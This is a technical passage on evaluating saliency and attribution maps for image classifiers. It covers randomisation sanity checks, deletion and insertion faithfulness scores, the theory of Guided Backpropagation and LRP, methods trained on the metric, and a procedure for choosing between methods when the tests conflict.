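Binder and colleagues suggest two ways to correct the layer-by-layer test. One is to compare scores only at pixels that affect $\varphi$. The evaluator applies the attribution method to the activations at the last trained layer, as in the VGG-16 experiment, and leaves out pixels that score zero. A noisy method gives almost no pixel a score of exactly zero, so the evaluator would leave out almost no pixels for it but many for a cleaner method. The methods would then be tested on different pixels unless the evaluator chose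 one set for all of them, for example by covering patches and measuring how much $\varphi(x)$ changes.

The other approach is to subtract the skip connections' contribution. Suppose the skip connection contributes scores of (5, 1, 0) to three pixels in both the original and randomised networks, while the path being randomised contributes (1, 0, 1) in the original and (−1, 1, 0) after randomisation.

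| Scores compared | Before | After | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | (6, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 0) | 0.87 |
| Randomised path only | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.87 |

The whole map looks as though it hardly responds to the weights, but the part that could respond changed completely.

LRP makes this subtraction easy because it divides relevance between the two paths, and a gradient can be split in the same way. Occlusion and RISE use only the network's outputs, so they have no separate score for each path. To compare them with LRP, an evaluator has to use whole maps and can only report the change in output alongside the maps.

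Binder and colleagues acknowledge that these refinements depend on the architecture, so the test is no longer universal. VGG-16 has no skip connections to subtract, while ResNet-50 has one around every block, and some of these connections contain weights that the test also randomises. Corrected scores from two architectures would therefore measure different things, so an evaluator should compare methods only within one network.

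## Checking whether a high faithfulness score is earned

The last two sections covered explanations that attribute the ranking gap to the randomisation test. But that test may be right, in which case Guided Backpropagation and LRP maps depend too little on the model and their faithfulness scores are misleadingly high. There are theoretical reasons to think that some of these maps contain little information about the class they are supposed to explain. A method can also score well on a faithfulness test because it alters pixels in the same way as the test does.

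### How Guided Backpropagation can copy the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU and a linear output layer. Its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. For a small patch $y$ of the image, let $w_i$ be the weights of filter $i$ and $v_i$ the weight connecting its response to the chosen class. The patch's share of the map is

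$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,w_i\cdot y>0} \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\,w_i \;\approx\; \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The sum covers only the filters that respond to the patch $y$. These filters all point within 90 degrees of $y$, and their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel on average, so the sum points in the direction of $y$. Adding up the patches gives an approximate copy of the image. The choice of class affects only $v_i$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)$ has the same average for every class, so every class gets the same copy. The plain gradient uses $v_i$ without the ReLU, so positive and negative weights cancel and leave only noise.

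The averaging needs many more filters than there are pixels in a patch, a condition that is easy to meet when patches are small. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat. A random fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, it produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

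The theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks, whose filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so the reconstruction leaves out patches without edges. On an untrained VGG-16 network, Guided Backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the whole image, while on the trained network much of the background disappeared. Randomising only the fully connected top layers barely changed the map. Training therefore affects these maps mainly through the convolutional layers.

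To explain why the trained network's maps hardly vary by class, Nie and colleagues point out that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar weight histograms. This is a weak step in the argument, because a histogram doesn't record which input each weight multiplies, so two units with the same histogram can respond to quite different patterns. The experiments are better evidence than this part of the theory.

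### How LRP can lose information from the upper layers

A different argument covers LRP. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied the rule that passes on only positive contributions, which is LRP with β = 0. Each layer multiplies the relevance from above by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, so the map of an $n$-layer network is

$$M = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n R_n$$

where $R_n$ is the relevance at the output. For example, suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix:

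$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If one class puts all its relevance on the first unit and another class puts it all on the second, their maps soon become almost identical:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

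Each layer mixes the two units' relevance, and because the matrices have no negative entries, later layers can't separate it again. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, an infinite product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, $c\gamma^{T}$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $c$ times the number $\gamma^{T}v$, so the upper layers can change the map's scale and sign but not its pattern.

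Negative entries can prevent this. A matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1). The two vectors are still at right angles, and repeated multiplication keeps them that way.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem alone can't show how similar their maps become. Convolutions also slow the convergence, because a small filter mixes relevance only between neighbouring locations. To measure the convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both down to the lower layers and computed the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means the two resulting vectors point in the same direction. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network.

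| LRP rule | Does the theorem apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, equivalent to gradient × input in many ReLU networks | No | No convergence |
| β = 0 | Yes | Similarity of at least 0.99 |
| β = 1 | No | Similarity of at least 0.99 |
| β = 4 | No | Considerable convergence on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, β = 0 or 1 in convolutional layers | Only to the β = 0 layers | Convergence in the convolutional layers |

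They computed the similarity separately at each location in convolutional layers. A high value therefore means that the relevance at each location has a fixed pattern, but the upper layers may still determine which locations get the most relevance. They saw this on VGG-16 with the mixed rule in the last row, where randomising the upper layers made parts of the map brighter or dimmer without changing the fine detail.

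Two of the three LRP versions in Binder and colleagues' experiment used β = 0 and β = 1, so convergence could explain why their maps changed so little under randomisation. Sixt and colleagues did not test the third version, which varies β from unit to unit. Convergence cannot explain why ε-LRP kept more rank structure than the other existing methods on VGG-16 in *Playing the Network Backward*, because the ε-rule is close to the basic rule, which does not converge. The γ-rule keeps negative contributions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either, although it approaches the β = 0 rule as γ grows.

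The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation either, because the method's extra ReLU stops the backward pass from being a product of matrices. For this method, Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' theory. They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept Guided Backpropagation maps identical as randomisation progressed through the early layers. The bug made the maps seem less dependent on those layers than they are, but Sixt and colleagues confirmed that randomising the last layer doesn't change the maps.

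### How a class-blind map can do well on deletion

A method that gives the same map for every class can still get an excellent deletion score if the image contains only one object, because removing that object lowers the score of the predicted class and probably of many similar classes too. Removing edges may also lower these scores, since so many features depend on them.

To see the problem, suppose an image shows a dog and a cat on a floor. The dog patch adds 6 to the dog logit only, the cat patch adds 5 to the cat logit only, and the floor patch adds 1 to both. A class-blind map ranks the patches dog, cat, floor. The table shows the outputs as the evaluator removes the patches in that order, and the deletion score is the mean of those outputs.

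| Class | Class-blind order | Mean | Best order for the class | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 7, 1, 1, 0 | 2.25 | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| Cat | 6, 6, 1, 0 | 3.25 | 6, 1, 0, 0 | 1.75 |

The class-blind map is nearly optimal for the dog and much worse for the cat. An evaluator who tests only the highest-scoring class would see only the dog result. Binder and colleagues tested only that class even when they repeated their experiment on MSCOCO, whose photographs contain multiple objects, so their results there don't rule out the problem. Sixt and colleagues suggest that class-insensitivity went unnoticed for so long partly because images in the usual datasets contain only one class of object.

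*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* traces both sides of the ranking gap to one property. It proves a version of Nie and colleagues' theorem that also covers LRP with β = 0 and assumes only that the random weights favour no direction. It concludes that modified BP maps show the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. Such a map would change little when the weights are randomised, yet still mark pixels whose removal affects the network's output.

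If this is right, the deletion score correctly indicates that the map finds pixels that support the predicted class, "dog". But it would be a mistake to take the score as evidence that the map explains why the network chose "dog" over "cat". Sarpong and Commey describe failures of this kind as using a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer.

### Scoring maps made without the model

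To measure directly how much of a faithfulness score a map can get without any information about the model, researchers can score control maps, such as edge maps, central blobs or random noise, alongside the attribution maps.

Tomsett and colleagues ran this check with an edge map on CIFAR-10. It ranked among the best maps when they removed the lowest-scored pixels first, but not when they removed the highest-scored ones first. It also had the lowest one-pixel faithfulness correlation. In highest-first removal, the edge map did better when they replaced pixels with random colours than when they used the average colour. They explain that replacing every pixel along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves its outline in place.

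They also tested deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the β = 0 rule in most layers. It behaved much like the edge map, doing well on lowest-first removal. On highest-first removal, it was indistinguishable from the gradient when the replacement was the average colour, and worse when the replacement was random colours. In Binder and colleagues' results, by contrast, LRP clearly beat the gradient. Losing information from the upper layers therefore doesn't guarantee a good deletion score, at least on a small network with tiny images.

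In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) scored two control maps on video classifiers, one random and one that gives the centre the highest scores. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score when each map ranks locations within the frames and hidden locations are filled with the dataset's average colour. Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, MambaLRP is LRP adapted to Mamba networks, and READ is the paper's own method.

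| Map | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |

On Something-Something V2, which shows people handling objects, the central map scored about half as high as Integrated Gradients, even though it doesn't use the classifier. On COIN, a collection of instructional videos, it scored almost zero. A central map's score therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and a method's score is hard to interpret without a central map for comparison. Still, the central map scored far below MambaLRP, so central objects alone can't explain MambaLRP's score.

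None of these experiments shows whether Guided Backpropagation's faithfulness score is earned. Tomsett and colleagues and Trędowicz and colleagues didn't include the method, and Binder and colleagues didn't include control maps. Sixt and colleagues note that Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both did worse than random removal in ROAR, which is a hint that the score isn't earned. But that result comes from retrained networks, not the original classifier.

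The most useful control for Guided Backpropagation would be its own map for an unrelated class. The evaluator would remove pixels in that map's order and record the output for the predicted class. If the deletion score is as good as with the correct map, the method's success does not depend on information about the class. A comparison with an edge map blurred to the same smoothness would then show whether the method does better than tracing edges.

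### Comparing maps for two classes

The two-class control from the previous section is a class-sensitivity check. Two research groups have run such checks on modified backpropagation methods.

Sixt and colleagues used SSIM to compare maps for the correct class and a random one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in their other experiment and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Nie and colleagues measured the distance between maps for two random classes, averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images. On VGG-16, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

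Noise can score well on this check, as it can on the randomisation test. The gradient maps for two classes were also far apart on an untrained VGG-16, which has learned nothing about either class. Two maps of independent noise, each of length 1, are typically about 1.41 apart, much further than two accurate maps that share some evidence. A large distance is therefore weak evidence that a map explains its class. A distance close to zero is much stronger evidence that the maps fail to explain their classes, provided that the two classes depend on different parts of the image.

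The logits for two dog breeds may depend on nearly the same pixels, so the evaluator should choose unrelated classes, ideally ones that both appear in the photograph. The patch-covering reference from the previous section also works here, if the evaluator compares the drops in the two classes' logits instead of the drops in two networks. If the maps are much more alike than the drops, the method has lost information about the class. The sign of the maps also matters in this comparison. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a β = 0 map without changing its pattern, so in their randomisation test they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity.

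Some versions of LRP, such as Contrastive LRP, improve class-sensitivity by subtracting a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. Sixt and colleagues argue that this leaves the underlying convergence in place. When two maps are almost the same, their difference can look very specific to the class even though it is a tiny part of either map. Passing the class-sensitivity check is therefore more convincing if the map left after subtraction also does well on deletion for both classes.

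### Training on the test

Perturbation-based methods such as RISE and occlusion carry a different risk, because they alter pixels much as the faithfulness measures do. Some newer methods even train a network to get good insertion or deletion scores.

Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM attaches a second network to the classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. The second network reads the classifier's internal features and produces a map. Each training step works as follows:

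1. Add random noise to the map's scores, so that training also tries slightly different rankings.
2. Pick a random number $k$ and keep the $k$ highest-scored pixels.
3. Replace all the others with zeros, a blur or noise, chosen at random.
4. Run the classifier on the result and adjust the second network to raise the softmax score of the class that the classifier predicted for the original image.

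The insertion score is the average of that softmax score over all values of $k$, so the training target is essentially the test score. Keeping or removing a pixel is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful derivative, so the adjustment uses a smooth approximation to that choice. Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and drew six values of $k$ per image.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network called AHA on deletion and insertion together. They divide the image into a grid and average the map's scores in each cell. An ordinary sort of the cells would again have no useful derivative, so they use a soft sort, which gives each cell a share of every rank. Suppose two cells score 0.9 and 0.2, and the target scores for first and second place are 1 and 0.5. With a temperature of 0.1 and no added noise, the soft sort gives the first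 cell 97% of first place and the second cell 3%. The first mask then removes 97% of the first cell and 3% of the second. Training lowers the softmax score when high-ranked cells are missing and raises it when only those cells are present.

Schinagl and colleagues worry that training on single pixels would teach AHA to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so they vary the size and position of the grid and penalise isolated peaks. They acknowledge unusually directly that a map can get a high faithfulness score for the wrong reasons.

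These methods can be defended on the grounds that they optimise the right target. If faithfulness means predicting how the output changes when someone removes pixels, a method that learns to make this prediction is learning to be faithful. Møller and colleagues call direct optimisation a principled approach, on the assumption that these curves measure something desirable.

But a good score then shows success only at the kind of removal used in training. In the linear classifier from earlier, the best map for replacing pixels with zeros differs from the best map for darkening them, so a method could learn either map perfectly and do badly on the other test. A single ranking can also be a poor summary of what removal does. If pixel A alone raises the output to 0.5, while pixels B and C raise it to 1 but only together, the best single pixel is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gets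 both right. Schinagl and colleagues accept that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

### Results on tests the methods did not train on

Møller and colleagues' comparison of three replacement rules doesn't answer this objection, because they trained Ra-NEM on all three. In a more useful experiment, they trained separate versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt, each on one rule, and scored them all with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion.

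| Replacement rule in training | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Blur | 0.450 |
| Noise | 0.465 |
| Zero | 0.464 |
| All three | 0.468 |

The version trained on noise had seen neither of the test's replacement rules, yet it did about as well as the version trained on all three. When Ra-NEM was retrained five times for ResNet50 with the same settings, the scores varied by 0.021, more than any difference in this table. Its high score therefore doesn't seem to depend on matching the replacement rule. But the training task was very close to the test, since both keep the highest-scored pixels and record the same softmax score.

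Schinagl and colleagues tried a replacement rule outside the usual set, ROAD's noisy linear imputation, on a vision transformer and 5,000 ImageNet images. The table compares it with the ordinary test on the same images. For each image, MDA searches for a ranking with good insertion and deletion scores. TIS and ViT-CX estimate patch importance without training on either score. The ROAD column shows the result for lowest-first removal minus the result for highest-first removal, so higher is better in both columns.

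| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |

AHA stays in first place, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA falls from above TIS to below it. We would expect this if part of AHA's and MDA's advantage were specific to the test they optimise. It isn't proof, because AHA's large lead also depended on other settings. On the full set of 50,000 validation images, with scores averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements, TIS was already ahead of AHA, 0.496 to 0.473.

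They also compared AHA's maps with outlines of the objects in the photographs, and took the good match as a sign that the maps are not an artefact of the training target. But a map scores well on this comparison if it finds the object, whether or not the classifier used it, so a map that marked the main object regardless of class would do well too.

### Trained maps and the randomisation test

AHA's network processes the image with DINOv3, a separate vision model, and takes the class as a label. Once trained, it produces maps without using the classifier, so randomising the classifier's weights would not change the map for a given class.

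Ra-NEM, by contrast, reads the classifier's internal features, so randomising the classifier scrambles its input and almost certainly changes the map. Møller and colleagues take its good randomisation score as evidence that it hasn't learned a shortcut such as outlining the object, but a network trained to outline objects from the same features would also score well, because it could no longer find them once the features became meaningless. For both methods, the result of the ordinary randomisation test depends mostly on how the second network gets its input. A fairer test would retrain that network on the randomised classifier and compare the new maps with the old ones.

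Two further experiments suggest that AHA's separation from the classifier matters in practice. In one, Schinagl and colleagues took a network trained to explain one vision transformer and used it to explain another. Its insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.650, against 0.715 for a network trained for the second transformer. It got about nine-tenths of that score without access to the classifier it was explaining, and still scored higher than MDA's 0.624. The two transformers probably rely on similar features, so the maps may be largely correct, but the test can't show where the transformers differ.

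In the other experiment, the feature that the map should highlight was known in advance. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on such images rose to 100%. AHA, trained on the original transformer, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. When they refined the map for up to five steps using the new classifier's outputs, the highest scores moved to the circle.

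## Choosing a method when the tests conflict

Binder and colleagues advise evaluators to combine several tests but don't explain how to choose a method when the tests disagree. Much of the five-step procedure below is our own advice, and the brackets give each step's origin.

1. State what the map is for. (Our advice.)
2. Use the randomisation test only to pass or fail a method. (Binder and colleagues' conclusion. The way of setting the pass mark is ours.)
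3. Rank the methods that pass by faithfulness under several replacement rules, and report ties. (*From Flexibility to Manipulation* proposed ranking across many settings. The rule for ties is ours.)
4. If a method fails one test and excels on the other, find out why before dropping it. (Our advice, based on the causes that Binder and colleagues identified.)
5. Never average the two scores. (Our advice, which some researchers would dispute.)

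### What the map is for

Someone debugging a model needs a map that changes when the model learns something different, so the randomisation result matters a lot. Someone looking for the evidence for one class also needs a class-sensitivity check, because a Guided Backpropagation map can change under full randomisation but still be nearly the same for "dog" and "cat".

Comparing two models with different architectures is harder. The attribution method has to compute the same thing on both, which rules out Guided Backpropagation if only one of them has ReLUs. The evaluator should also train one of them twice from different random starting weights. If the maps from those two runs differ as much as the maps from the two architectures, architecture may not be what makes the latter differ.

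### Setting the pass mark

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a comparison on satellite and aerial images, also supports using randomisation measures to screen methods. It reports a limitation in one such measure but still describes it as valuable for spotting methods whose results depend little on the model.

To tell whether randomisation changed a map, the evaluator has to know how much the map changes anyway. We suggest adding slight noise $g$ to the image and computing

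$$\Delta = \rho\big(M(x),\,M(x+g)\big) - \rho\big(M(x),\,\hat{M}(x+g)\big)$$

where $\hat{M}$ now comes from a fully randomised network. The first term is how similar the map stays when only the image changes slightly, and the second is how similar it stays when the weights change too. The table uses made-up numbers, which for methods A and B are those of the earlier noise-correction example.

| Map | Trained network | Randomised network | $\Delta$ |
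|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Method B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Neither control map uses the network, and both fail. Random noise fails because two noise maps differ as much when the weights stay the same as when they are randomised.

The evaluator should repeat this with about ten sets of random weights. The noise map's $\Delta$ will vary a little around zero, and its largest value can serve as the pass mark. The noise should be about as smooth as the method's maps, because smooth maps correlate more by chance. In this example A and B both pass, but A's larger $\Delta$ doesn't make it the better method.

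Absolute scores are safer here because, by the symmetry argument, signed scores would let Integrated Gradients pass even if its maps ignored every layer below the top. Most methods will still pass, since the step is meant to catch only methods that barely use the model.

### Ranking the methods that pass

The evaluator should choose at least three replacement rules before looking at any results, and score a random order of pixels alongside the methods. *AgroVisNet* (2026) shows why the random order is needed. It tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a crop disease classifier, using 200 images. Their insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925 look close to perfect, but restoring pixels in random order scored 0.902, so the maps improved on chance by only 0.030 and 0.023.

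*AgroVisNet* also argues that insertion is more informative than deletion for its photographs, because leaves fill most of each one. That may be right, but an evaluator who chooses between the two measures after seeing the scores can always find a reason to prefer the one with the more flattering result.

We would rank one method above another only if it wins under every replacement rule, by more than the scores vary between repeated runs. Suppose three methods have these scores under three rules, where higher is better:

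| Method | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A and B both rank above C, but they tie with each other because B ranks above A under the second rule. The averages would have put A first and hidden this reversal.

### How reliable each test is

If one test were much less reliable than the other, an evaluator could simply trust the better one. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, the toolkit behind the earlier comparison of the three randomisation tests, to check this kind of thing. It looks at two properties:

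- Noise resilience is steadiness after a change too small to alter the predicted class. For example, MetaQuantus adds noise of up to 0.001 to each pixel, or multiplies each weight by a random number very close to 1.
- Reactivity to adversaries is the response to a change large enough to alter the predicted class, such as much stronger noise in the pixels or weights.

MetaQuantus calculates two numbers for each kind of change, small and large. The first comes from a Wilcoxon test of whether the scores before and after the change have similar distributions. The second is the share of cases in which an attribution method keeps its rank after a small change, or in which its score gets worse after a large one. The overall result is the average of the four numbers, and 1 is perfect.

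The table gives results for ImageNet. The last two columns are our averages over changes to the pixels and the weights. Pixel flipping is a deletion test, and faithfulness correlation compares the map's scores with how much the output drops when random sets of pixels are altered.

| Measure | Overall | Same rank after small changes | Worse score after large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation test | 0.697 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
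| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Complexity | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The randomisation test and pixel flipping are equally reliable overall, so reliability is no reason to prefer one when they conflict. The randomisation test gives steadier rankings, while pixel flipping responds more consistently to large changes. Faithfulness correlation did no better than chance on the ranking of methods. The ImageNet experiment ranked only three attribution methods, so a random ranking would keep a method in the same place a third of the time. A random score would get worse half the time.

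Hedström and colleagues emphasise that no measure they tested was optimal. This is partly due to how they calculate the overall score. If a small change shifts a measure's results at random, with no trend, the Wilcoxon test's p-value averages 0.5, so a good measure would typically get an overall score of about 0.875 instead of 1.

They also acknowledge that MetaQuantus can't show whether a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Complexity, for example, records how spread out a map's scores are. Its rankings were perfectly stable, but a map with scores concentrated on a few pixels can still mark the wrong ones.

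### When one test fails and the other doesn't

The evaluator should first make sure that both tests scored the same map of the same output. Sarpong and Commey give a protocol for disagreements between attribution methods, and most of it also works for disagreements between tests. The evaluator checks that both sides use the same output and feature size, then that they use the same baseline, and then checks how much of the difference is approximation error. A disagreement needs further explanation only if it remains after all three checks.

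The table gives the most likely explanations for each combination of results and what we would check next.

| Randomisation | Faithfulness | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | High | The map reflects what the model uses, or someone trained or tuned the method on the faithfulness measure | Use a replacement rule and a removal scheme that played no part in the tuning |
| Pass | Low | Noise, or a map that describes small changes to pixels instead of their removal | Filter out the noise and score again, then try a rule that changes pixels slightly |
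| Fail | High | Both networks rely on the same pixels, or the map finds the main object or its edges whatever the class | Compare the effects of covering patches in both networks, then compare maps for two classes and score an edge map |
| Fail | Low | The map mostly copies the image, or the code has a bug | Check the code and repeat with new random weights, then drop the method |

The third row matters most for Guided Backpropagation and LRP. If covering patches affects both networks in much the same way, the method should stay in the ranking. If the effects differ and the maps for two unrelated classes look alike, the evaluator can still use the method to find the main object but shouldn't use it to explain a class. Few methods will land in this row under our lenient pass mark, so the same checks are worth running on any method whose $\Delta$ is barely above the mark.

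### Why not average the scores?

Adding noise to a method's maps can raise the average of its randomisation and faithfulness scores even when it lowers faithfulness. The randomisation score here is 1 minus the similarity after randomisation. If a method has a similarity of 0.50 and a faithfulness score of 0.60, its average is 0.55. If noise then changes the randomisation score to 0.70 and the faithfulness score to 0.50, the average rises to 0.60, although the maps now predict the output less well.

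*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for a combined score. Its measure, ARCC, is the harmonic mean of ROAD, coherency and a score for how little of the image the map highlights. Coherency is high if a map stays the same when the image is masked by the map itself. The harmonic mean is low if any one of the three is low, so it is harder to get a high score with an empty or completely full map.

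Domeniconi and colleagues checked the measures against pictures in which the relevant region is known. The images show coloured circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds are equally common in all six classes, so they can't help the classifier. The researchers made maps with ten attribution methods on four networks, and correlated each measure with how closely the maps matched the shapes. ARCC had the highest correlation. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and plain ROAD were about equally good.

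However, ARCC doesn't include a randomisation score, so its success is not evidence for combining randomisation tests with faithfulness measures. A harmonic mean wouldn't solve the noise problem either, because in the example above it rises from 0.545 to 0.583 when the noise is added.

### Applying the procedure to nine methods

We can't calculate the pass mark from Møller and colleagues' comparison, because they didn't score control maps in the randomisation test or report how well each map correlates with the map of a slightly noisy copy. But the highest positive correlation on any network was 0.302, for NEMt on ResNet50, so all nine methods would probably pass. We would have to retest Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP with absolute scores, though.

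The ranking by faithfulness then depends on the network.

| Network | First | Close behind |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ra-NEM, 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | Ra-NEM, 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| VGG16 | RISE, 0.532 | IBA, 0.522; Grad-CAM++, 0.502 |
| ViT | Ra-NEM, 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |

Ra-NEM has the highest average but comes fifth on VGG16. Its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on ViT did not reach Møller and colleagues' significance threshold, so we would report both pairs as ties. The ResNet50 lead looks even less secure because five retrained versions of Ra-NEM scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the published 0.607. Their average lead over RISE is 0.023, about the same as the range of their scores.

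ConvNeXt has the clearest winner, Ra-NEM. Its lead over NEMt was significant, and it also beat RISE and Integrated Gradients under all three replacement rules. But nobody tried those rules on NEMt, and Ra-NEM was trained on a task very close to the test. According to the table of combinations, the result therefore needs checking with a different kind of removal before anyone accepts it.

On VGG16, Møller and colleagues compared each method only with Ra-NEM, so we don't know whether the small differences between RISE, IBA and Grad-CAM++ are significant. An evaluator could choose between them on speed and randomisation scores. RISE took more than 1,000 times as long as Grad-CAM++, which matters to someone who needs a map for every frame of a video. IBA and Grad-CAM++ had clearly negative randomisation scores on this network, so an evaluator should find out why their maps partly invert before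 choosing either.

### Breaking a tie with a known region

If two methods tie, the evaluator can train a network on a task designed so that only one part of each image can determine the answer, then see which method finds that part. Yona and Greenfeld used such tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) to challenge the usual verdict on Guided Backpropagation.

They argue that the original randomisation test confuses the effect of the model with the effect of the task. In a handwritten-digit image, the digit is the only object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct method would give similar maps for both. To separate the two effects, they average over several tasks $t$ that the same image could belong to:

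$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(M_t(x) - \hat{M}(x)\big)\,P(t \mid x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, $\hat{M}$ is the map from a random network, and $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. A method passes if $\Lambda$ is clearly different from zero.

In one of their new tasks, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. Guided Backpropagation's map of a whole digit then looked very different from its map on a random network. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The espresso came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the baboon from five that didn't. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. After fine-tuning, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso.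 Both methods had highlighted both photographs on a random network and on the pretrained network before fine-tuning.

Both methods therefore pass the redesigned check, and Yona and Greenfeld find no reason in it to prefer the gradient. They warn that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their evidence is example maps without similarity scores. The maps show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but fine-tuning can change the convolutional layers, which already shape these maps. They don't show that the method can explain two different classes on the same network.

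*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) does test this, using four photographs arranged in a square, two from the target class and two from other classes. A map's precision is the share of its positive scores that falls on the two target photographs. If those scores total 6 on the target photographs and 2 on the others, the precision is 0.75. An edge map would get about 0.5 if the photographs had similar amounts of detail, and because it is the same for every class, it would be wrong for the other classes too. The design assumes that the evidence for a class lies only in photographs of that class.

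Another option is to test attribution methods on networks where we already know which part of the image determines the answer. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoored networks, which are trained to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger pattern. A good map should then highlight the trigger.

### Why finding the region isn't enough

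A planted mark is often conspicuous, and a method may highlight it for that reason alone. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

The first network clearly used the watermark. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. But all five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark on all three networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the network had learned to link the watermark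 to a class explained at most 3%.

Not all of this is a mistake. The network trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had a watermark, so the watermark evidently affected its output, and an accurate map could show that. The network trained on the balanced version is a fairer comparison. Its score stayed at about 0.89 on every set of test images, yet the maps still highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues mention one possible justification, that a network may detect the watermark so that it can subtract it from the animal underneath.

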